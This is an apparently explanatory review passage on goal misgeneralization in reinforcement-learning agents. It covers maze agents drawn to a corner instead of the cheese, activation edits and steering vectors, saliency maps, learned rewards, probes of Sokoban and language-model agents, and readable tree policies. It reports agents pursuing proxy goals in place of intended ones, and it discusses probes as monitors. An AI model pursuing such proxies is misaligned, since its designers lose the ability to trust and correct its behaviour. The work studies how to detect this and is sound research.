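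Testers can rely less on guesses by first searching for levels where the agent gets low reward, then asking what caused it. In the open 5×5 grid, they can run every level and look for a pattern in the failures. In larger environments, they could search for levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a search during training, and it doesn't require knowing the proxy. For example, if the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, levels with the cheese far from the corner will have high regret.

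A regret search requires that the tester can build levels that reveal the proxy and can trust the reward function in them. The search will also find levels that are too hard for the agent, so someone has to distinguish wrong goals from capability failures. It can only vary what the level generator varies, so if every level has the same background colour, the search cannot reveal that the agent depends on it.

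Tests can easily leave out the important variation. If Shah and colleagues had varied only the terrain or the order of the coloured spheres, their agent would still have succeeded by following its expert partner, and the proxy would have stayed hidden.

Failing to find a proxy is therefore evidence only about the kinds of variation tested. The evidence is fairly strong if the test covered all of a small grid that the agent will never leave, and much weaker if the agent will meet new objects or other agents. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that working out the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which variables it pursues, and that such findings might hold in unfamiliar situations, though in 2024 they considered these methods to be at an early stage.

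## Inside a maze-solving network

Some researchers have looked for proxy goals inside the agent's network as well as its behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. They first described many of their results in a series of forum posts, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023).

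During this agent's training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 region of the maze. Going to the corner would bring the agent close to the cheese but often not onto it. The agent found the cheese in nearly every training episode, so it must have learned something about cheese as well as the corner.

The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 cells, and the agent always starts in the bottom left.

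### Sometimes cheese, sometimes the corner

When the cheese could be anywhere, the same agent went to it in some mazes but ignored it and headed for the top right in others. It made a four-cell detour to collect cheese on the right-hand side of one maze, yet ignored cheese only two cells from its starting point in another. Occasionally it reached neither target and settled in a dead end well below the corner.

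Mini and colleagues tried to predict these choices from the layout of the maze. They looked for mazes with a *decision square*, the cell where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. Out of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

The researchers then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, and tested its predictions on mazes they had not used to fit it. Three distances were useful for prediction.

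| Distances used to predict the choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps and in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and decision square to cheese in steps | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and decision square to cheese in a straight line | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

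The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each of these distances grew. Predictions using these distances together made nearly 40% fewer errors than always predicting cheese, so the agent's choice depends on the maze, not just on chance. The agent's distance from the corner at the decision square did not predict its choice on its own.

The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because if an agent placed a fixed value on cheese and discounted future reward, its behavior would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, not on how close it looked on the map. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps trigger cheese-seeking.

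The evidence for this is weak, because the two distances from the decision square to the cheese are highly correlated (0.886). Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, report that dropping the straight-line distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The same regression on twelve of Langosco and colleagues' other maze agents gave this distance no weight in three cases and the opposite sign in one.

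The evidence for the other two distances is stronger, since their effects had the expected sign in all thirteen agents. But the regression could exaggerate the effect of steps, because it measures success by whether the agent reached the cheese. An agent that chooses its moves at random from a set of probabilities has more chances to go astray on a long route. Grietzer and Turner therefore edited some mazes by hand, lengthening the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably made the agent less likely to take even the first step towards the cheese, which the extra chances to go astray would not explain.

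The distance between the cheese and the corner was the best single predictor of the agent's success. Monte MacDiarmid, another member of the team, mapped success against the cheese's position. The agent always succeeded when the cheese was inside the 5×5 training region and generally succeeded less often when it was further away, though the decline was not linear. The map cannot show whether the network responds to the distance itself or to something correlated with it.

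### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its layers have turned the image into 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly preserves the layout of the maze. These numbers are called activations, and there are 32,768 in all.

When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, a patch of high activations moved with it in eleven of the channels. Channel 55, for example, usually had values of about 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative values elsewhere.

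A channel could track the cheese without influencing the agent's moves. To test for influence, the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the eleven channels, and pasted them into the network while it processed the first maze. The remaining layers then computed the agent's move as usual. If these channels matter only because they indicate where the cheese is, the copied activations should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved.

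Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed 11% of the time. The channels therefore influence the agent largely through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, or the second percentage would be close to zero.

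The result was less impressive on a broader measure, the average change in the agent's action probabilities across all the free cells in 30 mazes. The change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the position of the cheese made little difference. This contrast supports the researchers' account of the first eleven channels, but the 0.88% is larger than they expected. They suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour. The average may also hide large changes at a few important cells, because most cells in a maze leave the agent little choice.

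### Sending the agent to a chosen cell

If these channels direct the agent to the cheese, changing them by hand should send it somewhere else. Mini and colleagues picked a target in the maze, found the matching cell in channel 55, and set that cell's activation to +5.5 at every step. The image still showed the cheese in its real position. In many mazes the agent ignored the cheese and walked to the target.

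To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability of each correct move on the direct route to the target and took the geometric mean:

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. This allows a fair comparison between near and distant targets. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all possible targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It was 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

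These numbers are not success rates. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wasted move only about 1% of the time. It could still reach the target after a pause or a wrong turn. The average also combines targets that are easy to reach with others that are very hard.

The edits worked best near the agent's usual route from the bottom left to the top right. One researcher guessed, without calculating the rates, that in the largest mazes an edit would succeed about half the time for the top left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom right. The agent was harder to control in small mazes than in large ones, and in some mazes the edits had no visible effect.

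Real cheese often fails to attract the agent in the same places. When the researchers inserted activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right. This suggests that the network can detect cheese far from the top-right corner but give it little weight, in which case the failure would lie at least partly in how later layers use the information.

Putting real cheese at the target attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also respond to cheese in ways the eleven channels do not capture.

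### Subtracting cheese and adding the corner

Another kind of edit changes all 32,768 activations at once. To make a "cheese vector", the researchers ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at its starting cell, once with the cheese and once without it. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations. They then adjusted the activations A at every later step:

A′ = A + α · (A_cheese − A_no cheese).

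With α = −1, this subtracts the cheese vector. At the starting cell, the subtraction gives the activations for the maze without cheese. At other cells it may not, because the agent's position also affects the activations.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The agent usually went to the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves incoherent, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

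Adding the "cheese vector" (α = +1) did not make the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two cells of its original position. Both findings make more sense if subtracting the vector hides cheese at one particular place rather than reducing a general desire for cheese. Adding it would then do little, because the network already registers the cheese there. With the vector subtracted, the agent behaved in several mazes exactly as if someone had removed the cheese, though in a few it did not.

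Turner (2023), in *Maze-Solving Agents*, made a similar vector for the top right corner. He opened a path to the extreme top right of an ordinary maze, then subtracted the network's activations in the original maze from its activations in the altered one. Adding this vector to the activations in the original maze often drew the agent to the corner, including in a maze where it had previously settled in a dead end below.

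The strength of the edit mattered in some mazes. In one example, applying half the vector had a minor effect, applying the full vector had a strong effect, and applying twenty times the vector pushed the agent down and to the left. Vectors from one maze often worked in others, but a vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger maze. Subtracting the corner vector did almost nothing, and Turner could not explain why.

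One reader suggested that the vector makes the network respond as if there were a path to the corner. Subtracting the vector would then have no effect when there is no such path to remove. On this account, the edit changes the network's representation of the maze without changing the agent's attraction to the corner.

When the researchers combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector, the agent ignored the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner. Turner repeated the cheese subtraction on the other maze agents from the same series. It worked on all of them except the one trained with cheese only in the corner itself, which never went out of its way for cheese. The result for the agent trained on a 2×2 region was ambiguous, because that agent rarely went for the cheese even without the edit.

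### Channels that point the way

The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looked for the error near the network's output. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second, so the channel seemed to signal "go up".

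The author then collected 25×25 mazes in which the agent was at a decision square and this sum was above 30. The cheese was inside the training region in 1,000 of these mazes and outside it in the other 1,000.

| When channel 121 is high | Cheese inside the training region | Cheese outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Up leads to the cheese | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| Up leads to the corner | 0.5% | 60.9% |
| The agent goes up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

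The layers after channel 121 respond to it in much the same way inside and outside the training region, but outside the region its signal usually leads the agent to the corner. Channel 73, which signals "go right", showed almost the same pattern. Some of the contrast may arise because decision squares inside the training region tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, which the author did not control for.

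To check that channel 121 affects the agent's moves, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. It went from failing to finding the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes, and from finding it to failing in 3.5%.

This is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but weaker evidence that the channel is a malfunctioning cheese detector. An agent that starts in the bottom left seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any upward push might have helped in these mazes. The modified agent still failed in nearly half of them, so much of the attraction to the corner must come from elsewhere in the network.

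### What editing adds to looking

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) mainly studied a maze network from the same series without changing its activations. In the first layer they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that responded only to the cheese. A somewhat deeper layer had channels that picked out the mouse, which represents the agent, but again none that picked out only the cheese. They suggested that the network might have learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in a similar place.

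Their further work makes that explanation less likely. When they grouped the first layer's pixels by their values across all 64 channels, the cheese stood out from its surroundings, so the information was present but spread over several channels. They could not decipher the layer that contains channel 55, where Mini and colleagues found a representation of the cheese by moving the cheese around.

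Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. When the cheese was in the bottom left, the map highlighted a broad area in the top right and only faintly marked the cheese, and the agent moved right with 69% probability. In another maze, the map highlighted the area near the cheese, yet the agent moved away from it. A saliency map can show that the cheese affects a decision without showing whether it attracts the agent.

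One possible explanation was that the agent used the corner as an intermediate step on its way to the cheese. If so, an agent placed in the corner should head for the cheese. In the maze tested, it had less than a 10% chance of moving towards the cheese. This counts against the explanation, but each of the saliency tests used only a single maze.

Editing a channel gives stronger evidence about cause than observing it, because the researcher changes one thing and leaves the image alone. When the agent walks to an empty cell after an edit to channel 55, the edit must be responsible. Observing that the channel is active at the cheese can't show that it affects the agent's behavior, since later layers might not use it.

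Setting an activation in channel 55 to +5.5 shows that a researcher can steer the agent through this channel, but it is weaker evidence of how much the channel matters in ordinary use, because +5.5 is about nine times the channel's normal value at the cheese. Copying activations from another maze keeps each channel within its normal range, so the 40% and 11% figures are better evidence of how the unedited network works. Neither method shows that the eleven channels are the only route by which cheese affects the agent.

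### Several goals or one faulty detector?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each more or less active depending on the maze. This fits *shard theory*, which Turner favours. It describes a trained agent as a collection of separate influences on behaviour, each stronger in situations like those in which training rewarded it. Cheese near the corner, which resembles the training mazes, attracts the agent more strongly than cheese far from the corner.

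The last-layer results suggest a simpler possibility, that the network has only one goal, to reach a target, but locates that target poorly. In training, the cheese and the corner usually lay in the same direction, so a detector that responded to a mixture of the two would have worked well. Outside the training region, the same detector would often point to the corner.

The last-layer post favors an explanation closer to the first. Many components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the final layers add up the pushes. The post speculates that the agent learned to go to the corner early in training and then began to learn about cheese, but training stopped once the score was perfect, before the old goal had disappeared.

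The edits halfway through the network suggest that several influences steer the agent, because the researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner separately. This isn't decisive, since a single faulty detector could also use both kinds of information. Recording many last-layer channels in the same maze would help. If some kept pointing to the cheese while others pointed to the corner, the behaviour would be hard to explain as one detector making one mistake.

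It is also debatable whether these influences deserve to be called goals. One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that any motivation in a network must consist of simple operations like this one. That is fair, but most of the edits look more like changes to where the agent takes the cheese to be than to whether it wants cheese. Grietzer and Turner also leave open that one simple goal could explain the behaviour, such as being near the corner, with a fixed bonus for touching cheese. They doubt that such a goal would predict the agent's choices well, but they had not tested it.

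A commenter on their post objected more broadly that the network was too weak to reveal much about how more capable agents make decisions. In a discussion of whether the training task was too simple, the commenter predicted that even a small change, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom right during training, would produce an agent that nearly always found it. One of the researchers disagreed, pointing out that even the agent trained on a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner.

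The commenter's prediction fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that training on a modest share of levels with the cheese outside the corner prevents agents from learning the corner proxy. The mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking may therefore be typical only of agents whose training only partly separated the two goals, which are also the agents in which a designer would most want to find a proxy.

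## Other ways of reading a goal from a network

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and watching which activations moved with it. A designer can start that way only if they already suspect a particular proxy. Researchers have tried several other ways of reading a network, which differ in how much the designer has to suspect in advance.

| What the researcher reads | What it showed | Could it reveal a proxy nobody suspected? |
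|---|---|---|
| The pixels that affect the critic's estimate | A CoinRun critic responds to the end wall at least as much as to the coin | It can suggest one, but the actor may have another |
| The pixels that affect a learned reward | A gridworld reward depends on whether a goal block is visible | Yes, and made-up inputs can confirm it |
| Channels that respond to particular targets | A maze agent uses the same channels for all its targets | Only among the targets tested |
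| A probe's predictions from the activations | Sokoban agents represent their future moves | Rarely, because someone has to choose what to predict |
| The network's weights | A Sokoban agent takes the route it finishes planning first, which is usually the shortest | Yes, but it takes a lot of work |
| A policy in the form of a decision tree | A MiniGrid agent follows the wall and avoids lava | Yes, if the tree is small |

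### Which pixels move the critic's estimate

Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, also called saliency maps, of the critic in CoinRun. They calculated the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the image, which measures how fast the estimate changes as each pixel value changes. If raising one value by 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.02, the gradient for that value is 2. The method that computes weight adjustments in training can also compute the gradients for all 12,288 values of a 64×64 colour image at once. They then averaged the three colours at each pixel, divided the map by its largest absolute value and blurred it slightly.

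In the maps, the wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws (blades that kill the agent) stood out only occasionally. Langosco and colleagues conclude from the maps only that the wall seems to matter more to the critic than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. Their comparison of 950 images is better evidence because it measured how the coin's absence affected the critic's estimate.

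The positive and negative signs in the maps were hard to interpret. Buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect. One possible reason is that some features nearly always appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total in training, but the second would give the wall a negative sign.

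Other researchers had already applied attribution to a hidden layer of a different CoinRun network, trained with the coin in its usual place. They found combinations of channels that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the critic's estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin. These responses don't show that the agent had learned to seek coins, because its actor could have learned to run right, as Langosco and colleagues' actor did.

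To check their findings, those researchers edited the weights to blind the network to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised that share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

Networks trained on few levels were much harder to interpret. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective and not fully blind. If the pattern holds more widely, many proxies will be harder to detect, because the lack of variety in training that allows them to form also makes networks harder to interpret.

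An attribution map covers the whole image, so it can highlight a feature nobody had thought of. But a map of the critic is weak evidence about the actor. In CoinRun, the critic valued a wall that the actor ran straight through. Mapping the actor's action probabilities would avoid that problem but might still miss the proxy, because "move right" doesn't correspond to any object in the image. The map might highlight only the obstacles on the way.

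### Reading a learned reward function

In some systems, the reward comes from a neural network that has learned to predict what people want. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that such a network may be easier to understand than a policy, because a goal can be much simpler than the means of achieving it. For example, "get to the airport" is a short description of a driver's goal, but the turns the driver takes may be hard to predict.

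A reward network was trained on an expert agent's play in an 11×11 gridworld with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The network learned to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. Learning from the true reward should be easier than learning from people's judgements, which are noisier.

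The true reward depends on both images, since the first shows where the block is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But the gradients were large only for the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule works in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

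To test the guess, they made up images that would not occur in training:

| Image after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Strongly negative |

These results confirm that visible goal blocks lower the learned reward. Yet when Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in a grid with two goal blocks, those that used the learned reward did almost as well as those that used the true one. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a block and slightly lower for other moves, so the agents still had a reason to go to a block. A wrong reward function can therefore produce the right behaviour, and reading the function doesn't show whether it will. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the learned reward would fail in a level with an object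 that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent to that object.

The method also revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display, which changes as soon as the agent scores. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the agent scores, and the learned reward depended on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but did not change the Breakout predictions.

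This is the best evidence that attribution can reveal an unsuspected proxy, but it applies to systems that learn their reward. The maze and CoinRun agents trained on correct, hand-written rewards, so they have no learned reward function to inspect, and their goals still misgeneralized.

### Looking for a goal that can be swapped

If one part of a network represented its goal and the rest computed how to achieve it, a researcher could read the goal directly or replace it. Researchers in two projects looked for such a part in small agents.

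In the first, a researcher trained an agent on a 4×4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. One key was always blue and another purple. In some phases of training, the agent received a reward close to 1 for the blue key and 0.1 for any other. In the phases between, it received the high reward for the purple key instead. The agent lost 1 point if it hit the obstacle, and picking up any key ended the episode.

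Early in training, the agent needed more than one phase to reach an average reward of 0.9 on either task. Later, it usually reached 0.9 to 0.95 by the end of each phase, and all ten random seeds gave similar results. The network must therefore have kept something useful after each switch between tasks. The researcher guessed that it had a separate goal component, which training could change without changing the rest of the network.

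The results could also be explained by the network keeping its skill at moving around, avoiding the obstacle and recognizing keys. The researcher planned a better test, which was to transplant part of the blue-seeking network into the purple-seeking network and check whether that network then collected blue keys. Without that test, the quick switching is only weak evidence that the goal is stored in a separate part of the network.

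The second project used Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted for Keys and Chests. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. To look for channels dedicated to each target, the researchers put a different object at the end of the same corridor in each of four runs and kept the agent's moves identical. Mostly the same channels were active in all four runs, but at different strengths. The average correlation between runs was 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

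Some channels in the first layer responded to a single kind of object, such as blue keys, but the later layers mixed this information. A classifier that used weighted sums of the third layer's activations still identified the agent's current target 99.3% of the time.

The researchers then checked whether the channels only looked mixed because each one combined several cleaner signals. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a layer's activations into features and then reconstruct the activations from them. An autoencoder has more features than the layer has channels (here four times as many), but it is trained to use only a few at once so that, ideally, each feature stands for one thing. The reconstructions preserved the agent's performance almost perfectly, but individual features could still direct the agent to several objects, depending on their strength. This is fairly good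 evidence against dedicated channels, though most of the edits used activations far above the normal range.

The researchers had found no separate goal to swap, but they could redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. They tested this in a maze with no locks and four arms, each containing a key or the gem.

| Number added | Layer | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
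| 0 | – | Blue key, 93% of the time |
| +4.8 | Fourth convolutional | Green key, 94% |
| −5.8 | Fourth convolutional | Red key, 52% |
| +0.30 | Second convolutional | Red key, 75% |

The first row suggests a proxy goal. The agent nearly always went for the blue key, which it had needed first in training, even though there were no locks and it could have gone straight to the gem.

The researchers think strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit, and fade as it collects each object. In one example, a channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during an episode. If so, raising all the activations would make the network respond as if the blue key were already gone. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the fourth, whichever objects the other three contained. This edit therefore acts on places rather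 than on a preference for a kind of object.

The explanation doesn't account well for the red key, and the researchers couldn't predict which number would produce which target. They also studied only one game and one small network. The project shows that a researcher can redirect an agent without having found a separate goal, so successful steering doesn't prove that the network contains one.

Some agents receive their goal as an input, which makes the network's representation of it easier to find. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that one such agent headed for the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself. When the researchers made one room's representation the opposite of the goal's, the agent went around that room. For such agents, mapping how closely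 each place's representation resembles the goal's could reveal a destination that no one had guessed.

### What probes can and can't find

A *linear probe* is a small model that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Several studies have used probes on agents that play Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

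*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to predict where the agent will move and which way it will push the boxes. The smallest probes have 160 parameters and read only the activations for a single square. A probe might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network, so the researchers compared the probes with ones that received the raw image.

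A successful prediction doesn't show that the network uses the information. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, therefore edited the activations to change what the probe predicted, and checked whether the agent's moves changed too. If h is the list of activations and p the list of the probe's weights, the probe's score for a move is h·p. To raise the score to at least α, they replaced h with

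h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the smallest change that works. For example, if the score is 1, α is 3 and ‖p‖² is 4, the edit adds half of p to the activations. Edits based on the box-direction probe had a strong effect on the agent's moves, which is good evidence that the network acts on a plan. But the researchers could not find anything that represented the value of one plan compared with another.

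Probes have since found similar information in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on MiniGrid mazes presented as text. Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information.

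*Represented but Not Used* (2026) used probes to estimate how good each available move was. In a grid task, this was measured by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map that the agent had seen. The language-model agents represented these values, but the values did not determine what the agents did. A probe could therefore indicate that an agent represents the better move just before the agent makes a worse one.

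Probes for future moves are more useful for detecting proxies than probes for the goal's position. An agent can represent where the cheese is and still go to the corner, but a planned route to the corner shows where it is heading. A monitor could read that route before the agent makes an irreversible move. Even with these probes, the monitor would need a distinguishing level, in which the cheese and the corner lie in different directions.

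### Reverse-engineering a Sokoban player

The most thorough study of a network's planning is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which examines the weights of a Sokoban network with about 1.3 million parameters. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and each layer carries 32 channels from one step to the next. The reward was 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

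The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 held parts of a plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels erased.

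Editing the channels that represent box and agent moves changed the agent's next move as intended 88.1% of the time. Edits based on the earlier probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for box moves and 20.7% for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The weights between these channels show how the plan forms. Some weights copy an activation to the next square in the direction of travel, so they are part of a transition model, which represents what each move does. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can form. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers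 removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. Four more networks trained with different random seeds developed broadly the same mechanisms.

This understanding led to a test that few people would have thought of from watching the agent play. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so shorter routes earn more, but the network's plan activations don't represent length. The network tends to pick whichever route connects to the target first, which is normally the shortest. The researchers set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and inserted partial plans that left two squares to complete on each. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter.

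"Choose the route that connects first" is thus a proxy for "choose the shortest route", and the researchers found it by reading the network. The proxy is mild, since they had to insert half-finished plans to make the two rules favor different routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a concrete example of a learned optimizer, a kind of system Hubinger and colleagues had analysed in theory. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say their research objective is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They conclude more modestly that they can identify plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function".

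The study establishes how the network plans and how it chooses between routes for a box. It also gives good reason to think that the network is trying to move boxes to squares that look like targets, because its plans start from the colours of those squares. It doesn't establish the network's goal more generally. The network wasn't trained in a setting where a proxy goal fitted as well as the intended one, so the study doesn't show whether the method can tell the two apart. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. They left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled.

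### Policies that people can read

Researchers can train a readable policy instead of deciphering a network after training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes SYMPOL, the method used in the MiniGrid case study of the wall-following agent. SYMPOL trains a decision tree, which chooses a move through a series of yes-or-no tests. In MiniGrid, each test checks whether a certain object is in a certain cell of the agent's view.

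Gradient-based training normally doesn't work on such a tree, because a small change to a question usually leaves every answer the same. SYMPOL keeps the yes-or-no answers when the agent acts but treats them as gradual when it calculates how to adjust the tree, so PPO can train the tree directly.

A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it. If the tree is a poor copy, a person who reads it learns little about the network. In LavaGap, a MiniGrid task where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap, an imitating tree with up to five questions per decision scored 0.458 on the larger of two grids. SYMPOL's tree scored 0.953, and an ordinary neural network scored 0.760.

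The wall-following case study used DistShift, where SYMPOL scored 0.939 against 0.951 for the neural network. Despite the good score, a reader of the tree could see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, or even to get around lava that blocked its way. Neural-network policies also got stuck when the goal and lava moved, but a designer looking at the networks would have had no warning of this.

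The researchers then retrained SYMPOL on levels with the goal and lava in random places. The new tree contained rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the randomized levels. Reading the earlier policy had helped the researchers both detect the failure and identify which features of the levels needed to vary.

The researchers had reason to be suspicious, since DistShift is designed to test whether agents cope with such changes. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a reader would notice a proxy in a task that seemed harmless. Agents with readable policies can also learn shortcuts. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* notes that both symbolic agents and deep networks came to rely on the opponent's paddle in Pong. A symbolic policy makes that dependence visible, but someone still has to read it and recognize that the paddle is the wrong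 thing to follow.

The main drawback of decision trees is that they scale poorly. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes (questions and final decisions combined) on five standard control tasks, which is few enough for a patient person to read. But on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the tree scored −57, while a neural network scored 241. Trees also do badly on images, because a question about one pixel reveals little about which objects are present. To use a tree in the corner maze, a designer would first need another program to turn the picture into a list of objects and positions, and that program might also rely on shortcuts.

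## Changing what the agent observes

A designer who has found or suspects a proxy goal can try to change what the agent observes so that it can't pursue that goal. If an agent without memory gets the same observation in two situations, its policy gives each move the same probability in both, so it can't pursue a goal that requires different moves in them. An agent with memory may still tell the situations apart by what it saw earlier.

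This rules out some proxies before training begins. It can also rule out the intended goal, if the designer removes something the agent needs.

### Three encodings of the 5×5 grid

Suppose the cheese is always in the top right corner of the open 5×5 grid during training, and the agent can start in any other cell. Columns are numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, so the corner is (5, 5).

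With *map coordinates*, the agent observes its own column and row and those of the cheese. In training, it can earn a perfect score with the rule "go right until column 5, then up until row 5", which uses only its own position. Seeking the cheese would require it to compare its position with the cheese's, for no extra reward.

Now suppose the agent observes only the offset to the cheese, so that (2, −1) means two columns to the right and one row down. If the agent is at (3, 5) on the top edge and the cheese is just to its left, the offset is (−1, 0). The offset is the same if the agent is at (5, 3) on the right edge and the cheese is just to its left. A corner-seeker should go right in the first case and up in the second, but the observation is the same in both. No policy based on the offset alone can therefore take a shortest route to the corner every time.

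Ruling out the corner doesn't teach the agent to find cheese elsewhere. In training, it sees only the 24 offsets that point up, right or both. The full set of 600 levels has 80 offsets, and 400 of those levels begin with one the agent has never seen. It may not act competently in those levels, in which case the designer has replaced goal misgeneralization with a capability failure.

A third option is an *agent-centred view* of the whole grid, which keeps the agent in the middle of the picture and shifts everything else as it moves. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) gives the size this view needs as (2h − 1) × (2w − 1) cells for a grid of height h and width w, which is 9×9 for the 5×5 grid. The cheese's position in the picture now directly shows its offset from the agent, but the picture also shows where the top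 and right edges meet, so the agent can still learn to go to the corner.

| Observation | Go to the cheese | Go to the top right corner | Always go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates | Possible, by comparing two positions | Possible, from the agent's position alone | Possible |
| Offset to the cheese | Possible, directly from the offset | Impossible without some wasted moves | Possible |
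| Agent-centred view of the whole grid | Possible, from the cheese's place in the picture | Possible, from the edges | Possible |

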